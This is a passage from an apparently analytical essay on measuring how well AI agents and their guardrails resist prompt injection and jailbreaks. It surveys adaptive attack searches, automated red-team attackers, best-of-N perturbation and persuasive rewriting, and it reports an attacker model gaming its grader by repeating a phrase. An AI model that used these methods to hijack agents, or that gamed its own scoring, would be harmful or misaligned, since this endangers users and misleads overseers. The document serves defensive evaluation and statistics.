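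Nasr and colleagues also conclude that the instruction-based guardrails, such as Spotlighting, offer no improvement over an unprotected model. That seems too strong, because a guardrail that can be broken can still make attacks harder. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% without it, though some of that gap may be luck because results vary a great deal between runs of the search.

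The list of 12 also omits an important type of guardrail, used in systems such as CaMeL, which makes the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted content so that planted text can't add a step. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do. The researchers left them out because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The result therefore applies to guardrails that depend on a model to recognise or resist an attack, not to every restriction a developer might place on an agent.

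### Other tests of agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight guardrails on two small open models, using 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, and had full access to the models and the guardrails. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the cases. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one model and 10% on the other.

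Their study also separates the effect of adapting to the guardrail from the effect of trying harder. One guardrail reworded all incoming text before the agent read it. With this guardrail in place, attacks optimised against the unprotected Llama 3 8B agent succeeded 8% of the time, while attacks optimised with the rewording in mind succeeded 54% of the time. A developer who tested only the first kind could have reported testing against powerful optimised attacks and still missed the weakness.

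*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes a better-controlled test of a stronger model. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The strongest of the benchmark's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time. A red team that included members of the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

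The red team developed its attacks on a random sample of user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and measured them on other tasks, so the 81% can't come from fitting an attack to the tasks used to score it. The attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other environments, which represent travel booking, banking and a messaging service. An attacker who adapts to the model may therefore not need to know much about where it is deployed.

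More recent models are harder to break, but the gap remains. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see how the target had responded in earlier rounds, but the target started each round afresh.

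| Target | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

This increase doesn't by itself show that the attackers learned anything, because 15 attempts give more chances than one. If every attempt had an independent 0.55% chance of success, Opus would lose 7.9% of battles, and there would be about an 18% chance that all 315 first attempts failed. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. Both attackers had 15 attempts per battle, but the one that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles, while the one without that history won none of 36.

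The models in the benchmark produced text and structured decisions rather than using real tools, and most pairings had only five battles per scenario. Jain and colleagues also revised the scenarios during development to favour ones in which attacks could succeed over several rounds. This probably makes the rise steeper than it would be in an arbitrary set of scenarios, though it can't explain the difference between attackers with and without a history.

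### Attacks that move from one model to another

Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The replayed attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against the original target, but in only 12% against the other two models. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

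A much larger contest showed the same asymmetry. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

This matters for the test of auto mode because Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against the older Opus 4.7. If the newer Claude models are more robust, the attacks were transferred from a less robust model to more robust ones, which is the direction in which transfer works worst. The same attacks worked far more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model may have been an easier target than Opus 4.7. The zero successes in the auto mode test are therefore weak evidence about attacks developed against Opus 5 with auto mode on.

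### Static templates against current models

The sharpest contrast in current models comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fable 5 was also one of the models in the auto mode test. A later version of the paper added Fable 5.1. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, from different companies, agreed that the response was harmful.

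Static templates, which disguise a request in a fixed way, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5 (0.04%). An adaptive search that explored several lines of attack at once succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

Those percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because each of the six static templates tried on a request counted as a separate attempt, while a whole adaptive search counted as one. The templates succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The adaptive search still succeeded on at least 8 times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many for Fable 5.

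Franco attributes nearly all of the confirmed jailbreaks to adaptive attacks, but this includes a method that rewrites each request persuasively without using the model's responses. Excluding that method, adaptive attacks account for 76% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5. The distinction matters more for Fable 5.1, where persuasion worked almost as often as the search (7.6% of requests versus 8.8%). A static test can therefore find serious weaknesses if it includes the right kind of attack, but it is hard to know in advance which kind that will be. The same persuasion method had worked on only 0.4% of requests against Fable 5.

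### Objections to adaptive tests

Many of these attackers had more access than a real attacker would. Someone who plants text in an email can't normally read a filter's confidence score or inspect the model. But the contestants couldn't either, and they still beat the guardrails. With a public product such as Claude Code, attackers can also install their own copy and practice on it. The objection about unrealistic access is stronger for an agent that a company runs privately. Carlini and colleagues argue that a fair attack must stay within the conditions under which the developer claimed protection. A developer can therefore legitimately limit its claim to protection against outsiders, but it shouldn't count on the design staying secret.

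The attacker had another advantage in the main tests by Jain and colleagues, because the target had no memory of earlier rounds. When the target kept that memory in a separate experiment, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. The lower figure is more realistic for a user who tries to jailbreak a model within one conversation, where the target can see the earlier attempts, and the higher figure is more realistic for an attacker who plants text on several websites, where the target usually can't.

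The effort an adaptive attack takes is also a reasonable concern. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a guardrail could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. Even so, when their evolutionary search succeeded, it took a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and guardrail. Franco's search found many of its successes at the first step. These figures leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort of attacking a strong guardrail, but they don't suggest that only a wealthy attacker could break a weak one.

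Several of these studies had few targets, but that matters little when the aim is to refute a claim that attacks almost never work. The 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign corresponds to about 77 of 80 scenarios, with an exact 95% interval from 89% to 99%. Even if the scenarios were strongly correlated, the true rate could not be near MetaSecAlign's reported 2%. Small samples are a bigger problem for the human contest, which tested each guardrail on a single combination of user task and attacker's goal, though with several models. The contest showed that people could break each guardrail, but not in how many situations.

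Much of the evidence concerns weak or old models, so the exact rates mostly don't apply to leading ones. The models that Zhan and colleagues attacked have seven or eight billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and nobody should expect half of such attacks to work on a leading model. But static tests missed weaknesses in every generation. In CAISI's large contest, people broke all 13 leading models at least once, and Opus 4.7 also did far worse when attackers could adapt and retry. Both adaptive and static attacks succeed less often against newer models, but the static rate is now often zero, which makes it impossible to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one by that rate.

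It is fair to design an attack after a guardrail's details are published, even if its developers can't respond before the test, because real attackers can also study a product for as long as it stays on the market. The developers can fix the weakness afterward, but the fixed guardrail then needs its own adaptive test.

Successful attacks on guardrails are more likely to be published than failed ones, so "twelve out of twelve" doesn't estimate what share of guardrails a good attacker could break. It does show that many different designs had serious weaknesses despite near-zero attack success rates in static tests, so such a rate is unconvincing on its own.

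### Signs that an adaptive test was too weak

An adaptive test can also produce a misleading zero, because the result is the same whether the search missed a working attack or no such attack exists. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of this problem in tests of image classifiers, and most of them also apply to agents.

The clearest sign that an adaptive search is faulty is that a fixed template breaks a scenario in which the search failed. An attacker who has more information, or who can revise each attempt, should do at least as well as one who can't. Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison case by case, because a search with a better average can still miss cases that a template breaks.

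If the success rate is still rising with more attempts when the test ends, the testers stopped too early. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, it was still rising after 15 rounds, so their figures are lower limits on what the same attackers could achieve. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps does not produce more successes. If an attacker with far more freedom does no better than a restricted one, the search for attacks is probably stuck. The search should also succeed against a positive control, such as a guardrail that the testers have broken on purpose.

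Readers should check what feedback the attacker received, because an attacker told only whether each attempt succeeded is guessing at random until one does. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second model grade each failed attempt from 1 to 10. But a score that doesn't track progress towards a successful attack can mislead the search. In one of their tests, an attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the guardrail. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in many tests of image defences, where the attempt with the highest possible score might still have failed.

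The attacker may also have refused to attack, since models with safety training sometimes decline to write harmful prompts. A careless test could count those refusals as guardrail successes. Franco avoided this by using models without such training, while Jain and colleagues list refusals among the limits of their benchmark. Relying on one attacker is risky even if it cooperates. For each target, Jain and colleagues' three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many battles.

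A report on an adaptive test should also explain what the testers changed to attack this particular guardrail. If the description of the attack would fit any other product, the testers probably reused an existing tool, a mistake Tramèr and colleagues found in tests of many defences.

A test can show none of these signs and still be too weak. After Athalye and colleagues published their list, other researchers began using it to pass or fail defences. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list doesn't describe every defence that merely hides its gradient, so a defence can pass all five checks and remain open to a stronger or better-tailored attack.

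## Setting the attacker's effort budget

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports two results from a test in which the model operated a computer by clicking and typing in its graphical interface. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each scenario and never succeeded while the model's extended reasoning was on. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of Shade, which succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios with the same number of attempts. That percentage corresponds to 11 of 14 scenarios.

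The number of attempts was the same both times, so a useful description of the attacker's budget has to include more than that number.

### The parts of a budget

Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes tests with several kinds of attacker.

| Part of the budget | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Finished attacks that could have succeeded | 200 per scenario in the tests with Shade |
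| Queries | Every call to the system, including exploratory ones | Up to 400 calls in an automated jailbreak test |
| Hours | Working time, per person and in total | About 74 hours by Trajectory Labs |
| Money | Pay, prizes and computing costs | $20,000 in prizes in the contest described by Nasr and colleagues |
| Skill | Experience, or the training of an automated attacker | Professional red teamers in the browser tests |
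| Knowledge | What attackers know about the model and guardrail | Contestants who don't know which model they face |
| Feedback | What attackers see after a failure | Notice that a filter blocked the request |

An attacker may send a hundred exploratory queries before making one serious attempt, so a report that counts only serious attempts can leave out most of the work. The type of feedback also affects how useful each query is. In the jailbreak test with 400 calls, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently.

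The budget should also include other AI models the attacker can use. Trajectory Labs, the company that tested auto mode, also spent its 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 help reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained one by also using a less capable model, after Fable 5.1 had answered requests that Anthropic's rules allow.

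Anthropic expects that less capable models would have produced comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the danger, which testers could check by giving the weaker model the same tasks without help. The result also shows why testers should state whether their attackers could use other models, since real attackers can and a test that forbids it covers only a weaker opponent.

### Starting from a particular attacker

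These quantities are easier to choose for a particular attacker than for attackers in general. Suppose a bank wants to know whether customers can jailbreak its support agent. The agent runs only on the bank's computers, so attackers have to practise on the live system, where they see its replies but not its filters' scores. If the bank locks an account after 20 blocked requests and thinks a fraudster could open five accounts, 100 blocked requests is a reasonable budget. The testers should see the same replies an attacker would and have no access to the filters.

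An attacker who plants text for Claude Code to read can practice for weeks on a private copy, with full feedback and no risk of detection, but may get only one attempt against each victim. A test of this threat should give the attackers a lot of practice, then a few attempts in scenarios they haven't seen.

In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic argues that real attackers typically don't know the target's set-up, and that they risk being detected if they keep trying. Both points apply well to the bank. For Claude Code, the risk of detection applies only to live attempts, because attackers can practise on a private copy. They still can't learn from that copy what files and services a particular victim has.

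The number of victims also matters, because a success rate that seems negligible to one user can be attractive to an attacker who targets many. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker will succeed once on average.

The money an attacker can expect to make helps set the upper limit on the effort budget. If each attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and earns the attacker $V$ when it works, attacking pays on average when $pV > c$. At a success rate of 0.2% and a cost of 50 cents per attempt, attacking pays if a success is worth more than $250. This calculation suits thieves better than spies or people who want revenge, who may keep going at a loss.

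### From one attempt to many

Since $k$ independent attempts, each with success rate $p$, all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

At a success rate of 1%, the attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts.

The same formula shows how much a clean test can promise against a larger budget. Putting in the 95% upper bound on $p$ after $N$ clean attempts gives an upper bound on success within $k$ attempts:

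$$1-0.05^{k/N}.$$

For the 720 clean attempts against each model in auto mode, the bound is 0.42% for an attacker with one attempt, 4.1% for one with ten and 56% for one with 200. Counting the 72 scenarios as the trials also gives 4.1%, because each scenario was in effect an attacker with ten attempts. For an attacker with 720 attempts, as many as the testers made, the bound reaches 95%, so a clean test gives very little assurance against such an attacker.

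The formula can overstate the risk because some scenarios are easier to break than others. Suppose an attack always works in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that 20 attempts per scenario will break 88% of the scenarios, where breaking a scenario means succeeding in it at least once. The attacker actually breaks 10%, however many attempts they make. Smaller differences between scenarios also lead to overestimates, because repeated successes in an easy scenario raise the average success rate without breaking any new scenarios. If the attempts within each scenario are independent and the attacker doesn't learn, the formula can never underestimate the expected share of broken scenarios.

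Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who adapts may have almost no chance of succeeding on the first attempt but a good chance on the fifteenth, and the formula can't account for that improvement if it uses only the first attempt.

### Published curves

The next table compares the formula with results from Anthropic's system cards. The computer-use and coding tests used Shade, and the models ran with extended reasoning but without guardrails designed to detect injections. The rows marked "mixed" come from a Gray Swan benchmark covering coding, computer use and other tools. Its attacks come from a fixed pool, so the attacker doesn't learn.

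| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, mixed | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Fable 5.1, mixed | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

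For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts that eight attempts would break 79% of the scenarios. Shade needed up to 200 attempts and still failed in three scenarios. If the attempts in each of those three were independent, the success rate in each was probably below 1.5%, compared with the average of 17.8%.

The computer-use test of Opus 5 shows how misleading an average success rate can be. Anthropic reports that 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About one in 13 attempts succeeded in that scenario, while none of the 200 attempts in each of the others did.

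Opus 5's result on the mixed benchmark is weak evidence that success depended heavily on the scenario. The published 0.2% could be any rate from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, so the formula's prediction could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7%. The observed 2.0% is just below that range. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is larger and provides much better evidence.

Fable 5.1 matches the prediction almost exactly, but a large mismatch was unlikely because only five of its 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack. If the runs were spread evenly over the benchmark's 37 scenarios and all five successes were in the same one, the expected share within 15 attempts would still be about 0.9%. When successes are this rare, results from a small budget can't show whether the formula will hold for a large one.

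Two tests can also have similar success rates per attempt but differ in the share of scenarios broken at least once. When Opus 4.8 wrote code without extended reasoning, 17.4% of Shade's attempts succeeded, nearly the same rate as for Opus 4.6 in computer use. Yet Shade broke 38 of the 40 coding scenarios (95%), compared with 79% of the computer-use scenarios. Reports should therefore give both measures.

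### The most recent results

On the mixed benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. For the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was 9.2% within 15. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its September *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

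These rates depend on the benchmark as much as on the model. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in its own card but 4.8% in the card for Fable 5.1. Between the two cards, Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark from 28 to 37 scenarios and from 1,130 to 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic began testing with a feature that routes some requests to an older model. So the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 itself became less secure.

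The same card reports new tests of auto mode in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. One succeeded against Fable 5, after the session had switched to the older Opus 4.8. For each model with no successful attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten such attempts would succeed is 2.7%. The red teamers had again developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the bound applies only to attacks transferred from that model.

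### Effort before the first attempt

For the coding tests in the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning, with and without the probes that scan what the agent reads.

| Attacker and guardrail | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
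|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade, no probes | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade, with probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, no probes | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The 200 attempts don't include the attacker's extra training, which made a very large difference. Anthropic fairly describes the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it later attacked. The 91% figure therefore doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. The older Opus 4.8 also answered some of the requests, but the stronger attacker hijacked Opus 5 too.

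A guardrail's value can also depend on the attacker's budget. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt to a fifth, which would help a lot if the attacker had only one attempt. With 200 attempts, the attacker still broke every scenario.

### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Testers often can't afford as many attempts as attackers will make, so researchers have looked for ways to extend the curve. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that makes random small changes to a harmful request and submits each version until one works. With 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded on 89% of the requests for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the share of requests broken within $k$ attempts, $S(k)$, approximately followed a power law:

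$$-\ln S(k) \approx a k^{-b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to the early attempts. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts, made from only the first 1,000, had an average error of about five percentage points.

Differences between requests can produce this pattern. For any one request, the chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts $k$. Easy requests break first, so the remaining ones are harder and the overall curve flattens. If success rates across requests follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$.

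A beta distribution fitted to Opus 5's first coding test, where Shade broke 13 of 40 scenarios, has an $\alpha$ of about 0.2. It predicts that 2,000 attempts per scenario would break about 23 of the 40, whereas the independence formula predicts all 40. The data can't show whether 23 is right, because a single fitted curve can't distinguish very hard scenarios from impossible ones.

An older curve shows how extrapolating from a few attempts can go wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. A beta distribution fitted to the first two points predicts about 85% for the third, which is closer than the independence formula's 99% but still far too high. Anthropic later reported that the benchmark had grading errors. Its newer figure for Opus 4.5, covering only indirect injections,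 was 16.5% within 100 attempts. The old curve is therefore still useful as a forecasting exercise, but it is a poor guide to how well the model resists attacks.

A test with no successes gives these methods nothing to fit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) avoids this problem by estimating each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, even when that probability is tiny. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 100,000 runs, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000. A test that ran each prompt once would almost certainly record no successes, but the trend suggests that a much larger set would contain a prompt that often works.

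Their method fits this trend using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record. After a suitable transformation, the highest probabilities lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank, and the researchers extend that line to larger numbers of prompts. They tested the forecasts on sets of prompts up to a thousand times as large as the set used to make them, and the forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the measured risk.

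Both methods assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. This assumption fits ordinary users, or an attacker who makes random changes, much better than an attacker who learns. No curve fitted to the earlier Shade's failures against Opus 4.6 would have predicted that a stronger version of Shade would break 11 of 14 scenarios.

### Hours without a break

Time is often a better measure of human effort than attempts. If the attackers find breaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ of about $3/T$, which is the rule of three again.

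In its 74 hours with Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak (one method that works on many different requests). The 95% upper bound on the discovery rate is therefore one per 25 hours of similar work. Counting each of the more than 6,500 requests as a trial would give a bound of 0.05% per request, but the requests were not independent.

The best-known example is Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. In a two-month bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, which gives an upper bound of about one such jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attack.

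In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels to test a newer version that refused fewer harmless requests. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

The two results are compatible. If people find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours will pass without one about 44% of the time. The versions, questions and rules also differed between the tests, so the comparison is rough. The first test supported the claim that universal jailbreaks took a lot of work to find, and the second didn't refute it.

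The weak part of this calculation is that it assumes a constant rate. Participants in the first test spent an average of about 16 hours each. The formula treats their combined time as if one person had worked for 3,000 hours, but an expert may be far more productive on the tenth day than on the first.

Suppose instead that a person's chance of finding a break in the next hour grows in proportion to the hours already spent. If the 183 people each worked for 16.4 hours, the test gives an upper bound on how fast the chance grows. At that bound, one person working for 164 hours, about a month of full-time work, would have an 81% chance of success. With a constant rate, the corresponding figure is 15%. A report should therefore give the longest time any one person spent as well as the total.

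Figures for testing hours also need to come with outcomes. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 testers spent over 5,000 hours on OpenAI's GPT-5. That is a serious effort, but we can't calculate a bound from it without knowing what the testers were looking for and how often they found it.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more people than a company could hire. In a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, nearly 2,000 people submitted 1.8 million attacks against 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that more than 60,000 succeeded, about one in 30. Nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts per rule.

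In the later contest that CAISI analysed, 464 participants submitted 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a success took about 200 attempts on average against Opus and 12 against Gemini. The two contests had similar overall success rates, but their models, scenarios and contestants were different, so the similarity doesn't mean that models had stopped improving.

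Contestants vary in skill, so a success rate per attempt describes the group as a whole rather than its best member. The rate also depends on the contest's rules. For its card on Sonnet 5, Anthropic held a one-week bounty with Gray Swan that covered 11 scenarios and hid the models' names. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. This limit keeps repeats of a working attack out of the count, so the results are closer to measuring the effort needed to find a new one.

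Success rates in that bounty were 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 14.29% for the weakest model. At 0.19%, contestants made more than 500 attempts for every success. The Claude models ran without the extra guardrails in Anthropic's products, while the other companies' models ran as their customers would use them, so the Claude products may have been even harder to attack. When Anthropic published its card for Opus 5, the corresponding bounty was still being set up, so the card had no results from a contest in which people attacked that model directly. Rehberger attacked it directly soon afterwards, on his own.

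### What an unclaimed bounty shows

A bounty pays for results rather than time, which attracts people with unusual ideas whom the developer wouldn't have known to hire. It also gives people who already have a working attack a reason to disclose it. If nobody claims the money, that suggests finding an attack would cost more than the prize.

That conclusion holds only if people tried to win the prize. A prize that few specialists noticed may remain unclaimed for years, so the organisers should publish the number of active participants and estimate their hours, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. Participants will also limit their effort. A specialist who values her time at $100 an hour and thinks she has a one in ten chance of winning $15,000 has reason to stop after about 15 hours. An unclaimed prize of that size is therefore weak evidence that the guardrail would stop an attacker who expects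 to steal a million dollars.

Someone who has found an attack may also prefer to sell it elsewhere or use it, especially if the prize is small or the rules forbid publication. A developer most needs to hear from the people who stay silent for this reason.

Finally, a bounty covers only the attacks its rules accept. Under the standard Anthropic applied to Rehberger's report on auto mode, a bounty would have gone unclaimed even though his attack worked.

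## Comparing two guardrails, or one guardrail before and after a fix

Published comparisons of guardrails often change something besides the guardrail, and many include too few attacks to detect a realistic difference. These problems can make comparing two attack success rates harder than it looks, even though any weakness in a shared test should affect both guardrails.

### When two rates can be compared

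Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. First, both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, with the same definition of success and comparable attack goals and budgets. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of that quantity, which requires a judge that works equally well on both systems.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. The paper compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's open model Llama 2. The new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the older one on 31%. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older method generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time.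 Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

They also tested whether repetition alone could produce harmful responses. They sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88%. The judges differed, so even these two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a sophisticated jailbreak that barely beats repetition isn't much of an advance. Ignoring the number of attempts can also make a guardrail look better than it is, if its developer allows one attempt per scenario and a competitor allowed a hundred.

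The second condition can fail even if the same judge scores both systems. Suppose that half the attacks on each system succeed, and that the judge labels 80% of the results correctly for each. On the first system, it recognises 90% of successes but mislabels 30% of failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures, so it reports 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

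### How many trials a difference takes

Suppose that guardrail A blocks all of 20 attacks and guardrail B lets through 3 of 20. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce such an uneven split if the guardrails were equally good. There are 9,880 ways to choose which three of the 40 attacks succeed, and in 1,140 of them all three are attacks on B:

$$\frac{\binom{20}{3}}{\binom{40}{3}} = \frac{1140}{9880} \approx 11.5\%.$$

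Including the opposite result, in which all three successes are against A, doubles the probability to 23%. Both figures are well above the usual 5% threshold. If each guardrail faced 20 attacks and none succeeded against A, at least five would have to succeed against B for the probability to fall below 5%.

A result above the threshold doesn't show that the guardrails are equally good. The exact 95% intervals run from 0% to 17% for A and from 3% to 38% for B, so B could be far worse. A developer who wants to claim that a cheaper guardrail is just as good should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule out a difference that large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, called equivalence testing.

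A test's power is the chance that it will detect a real difference. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' long-term memory, used 40 runs per condition and reports a power of 0.21 for telling a 0% success rate from a 10% one, so it would miss that difference about four times in five. This low power was acceptable because the effects the study observed were either tiny or close to 100 percentage points.

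Low success rates require much larger tests. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of independent trials needed for each guardrail is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The first constant sets a one-sided 5% threshold, and the second sets the power at 80%. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, automates this type of calculation.

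| Fall in success rate | Trials before the fix | Trials after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 155 | 155 |
| 10% to 5% | 340 | 340 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 37,000 | 37,000 |

Halving a 1% attack success rate would be a real achievement, but demonstrating it takes about 7,400 trials in total. Kaur's calculation requires only 458 trials to shift the odds between rates of 1% and 0.5% by a factor of ten. However, it assumes that every attack fails, and a guardrail with a true rate of 0.5% would block all 458 attacks only about 10% of the time. The calculation also compares two hypothetical rates for one guardrail, so it doesn't include the uncertainty that a second set of results would add.

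A comparison needs even more trials when their outcomes are correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test tripled once he accounted for groups of questions about the same passage. An equally strong correlation among attacks would require about nine times as many trials.

Developers who try several fixes and report only the best one gain the same unfair advantage as those who repeat a test until the guardrail passes. Holm's method, a standard correction, requires the best of ten fixes to meet a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. The correction works only if developers count every fix they tried, including unpublished ones.

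### Claude Code against Codex

In the Trajectory Labs test, none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. If all the attempts were independent, the probability of getting this split by chance would be about one in eight trillion under Fisher's test. The test used the same scenarios, number of attempts, success rule and browser tools for both products, so this comparison meets the first condition better than most.

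But attempts within a scenario were probably not independent. The most cautious analysis counts each scenario once, according to which product did worse in it. If the two products were equally secure and the 42 successes came from 42 different scenarios, the chance that Codex would do worse in all of them is one in four trillion. If the successes came from only five scenarios, the chance is one in 32, or about 3%. A two-sided test doubles that to 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Adding the results for the other two Claude models wouldn't help, because those models faced the same scenarios.

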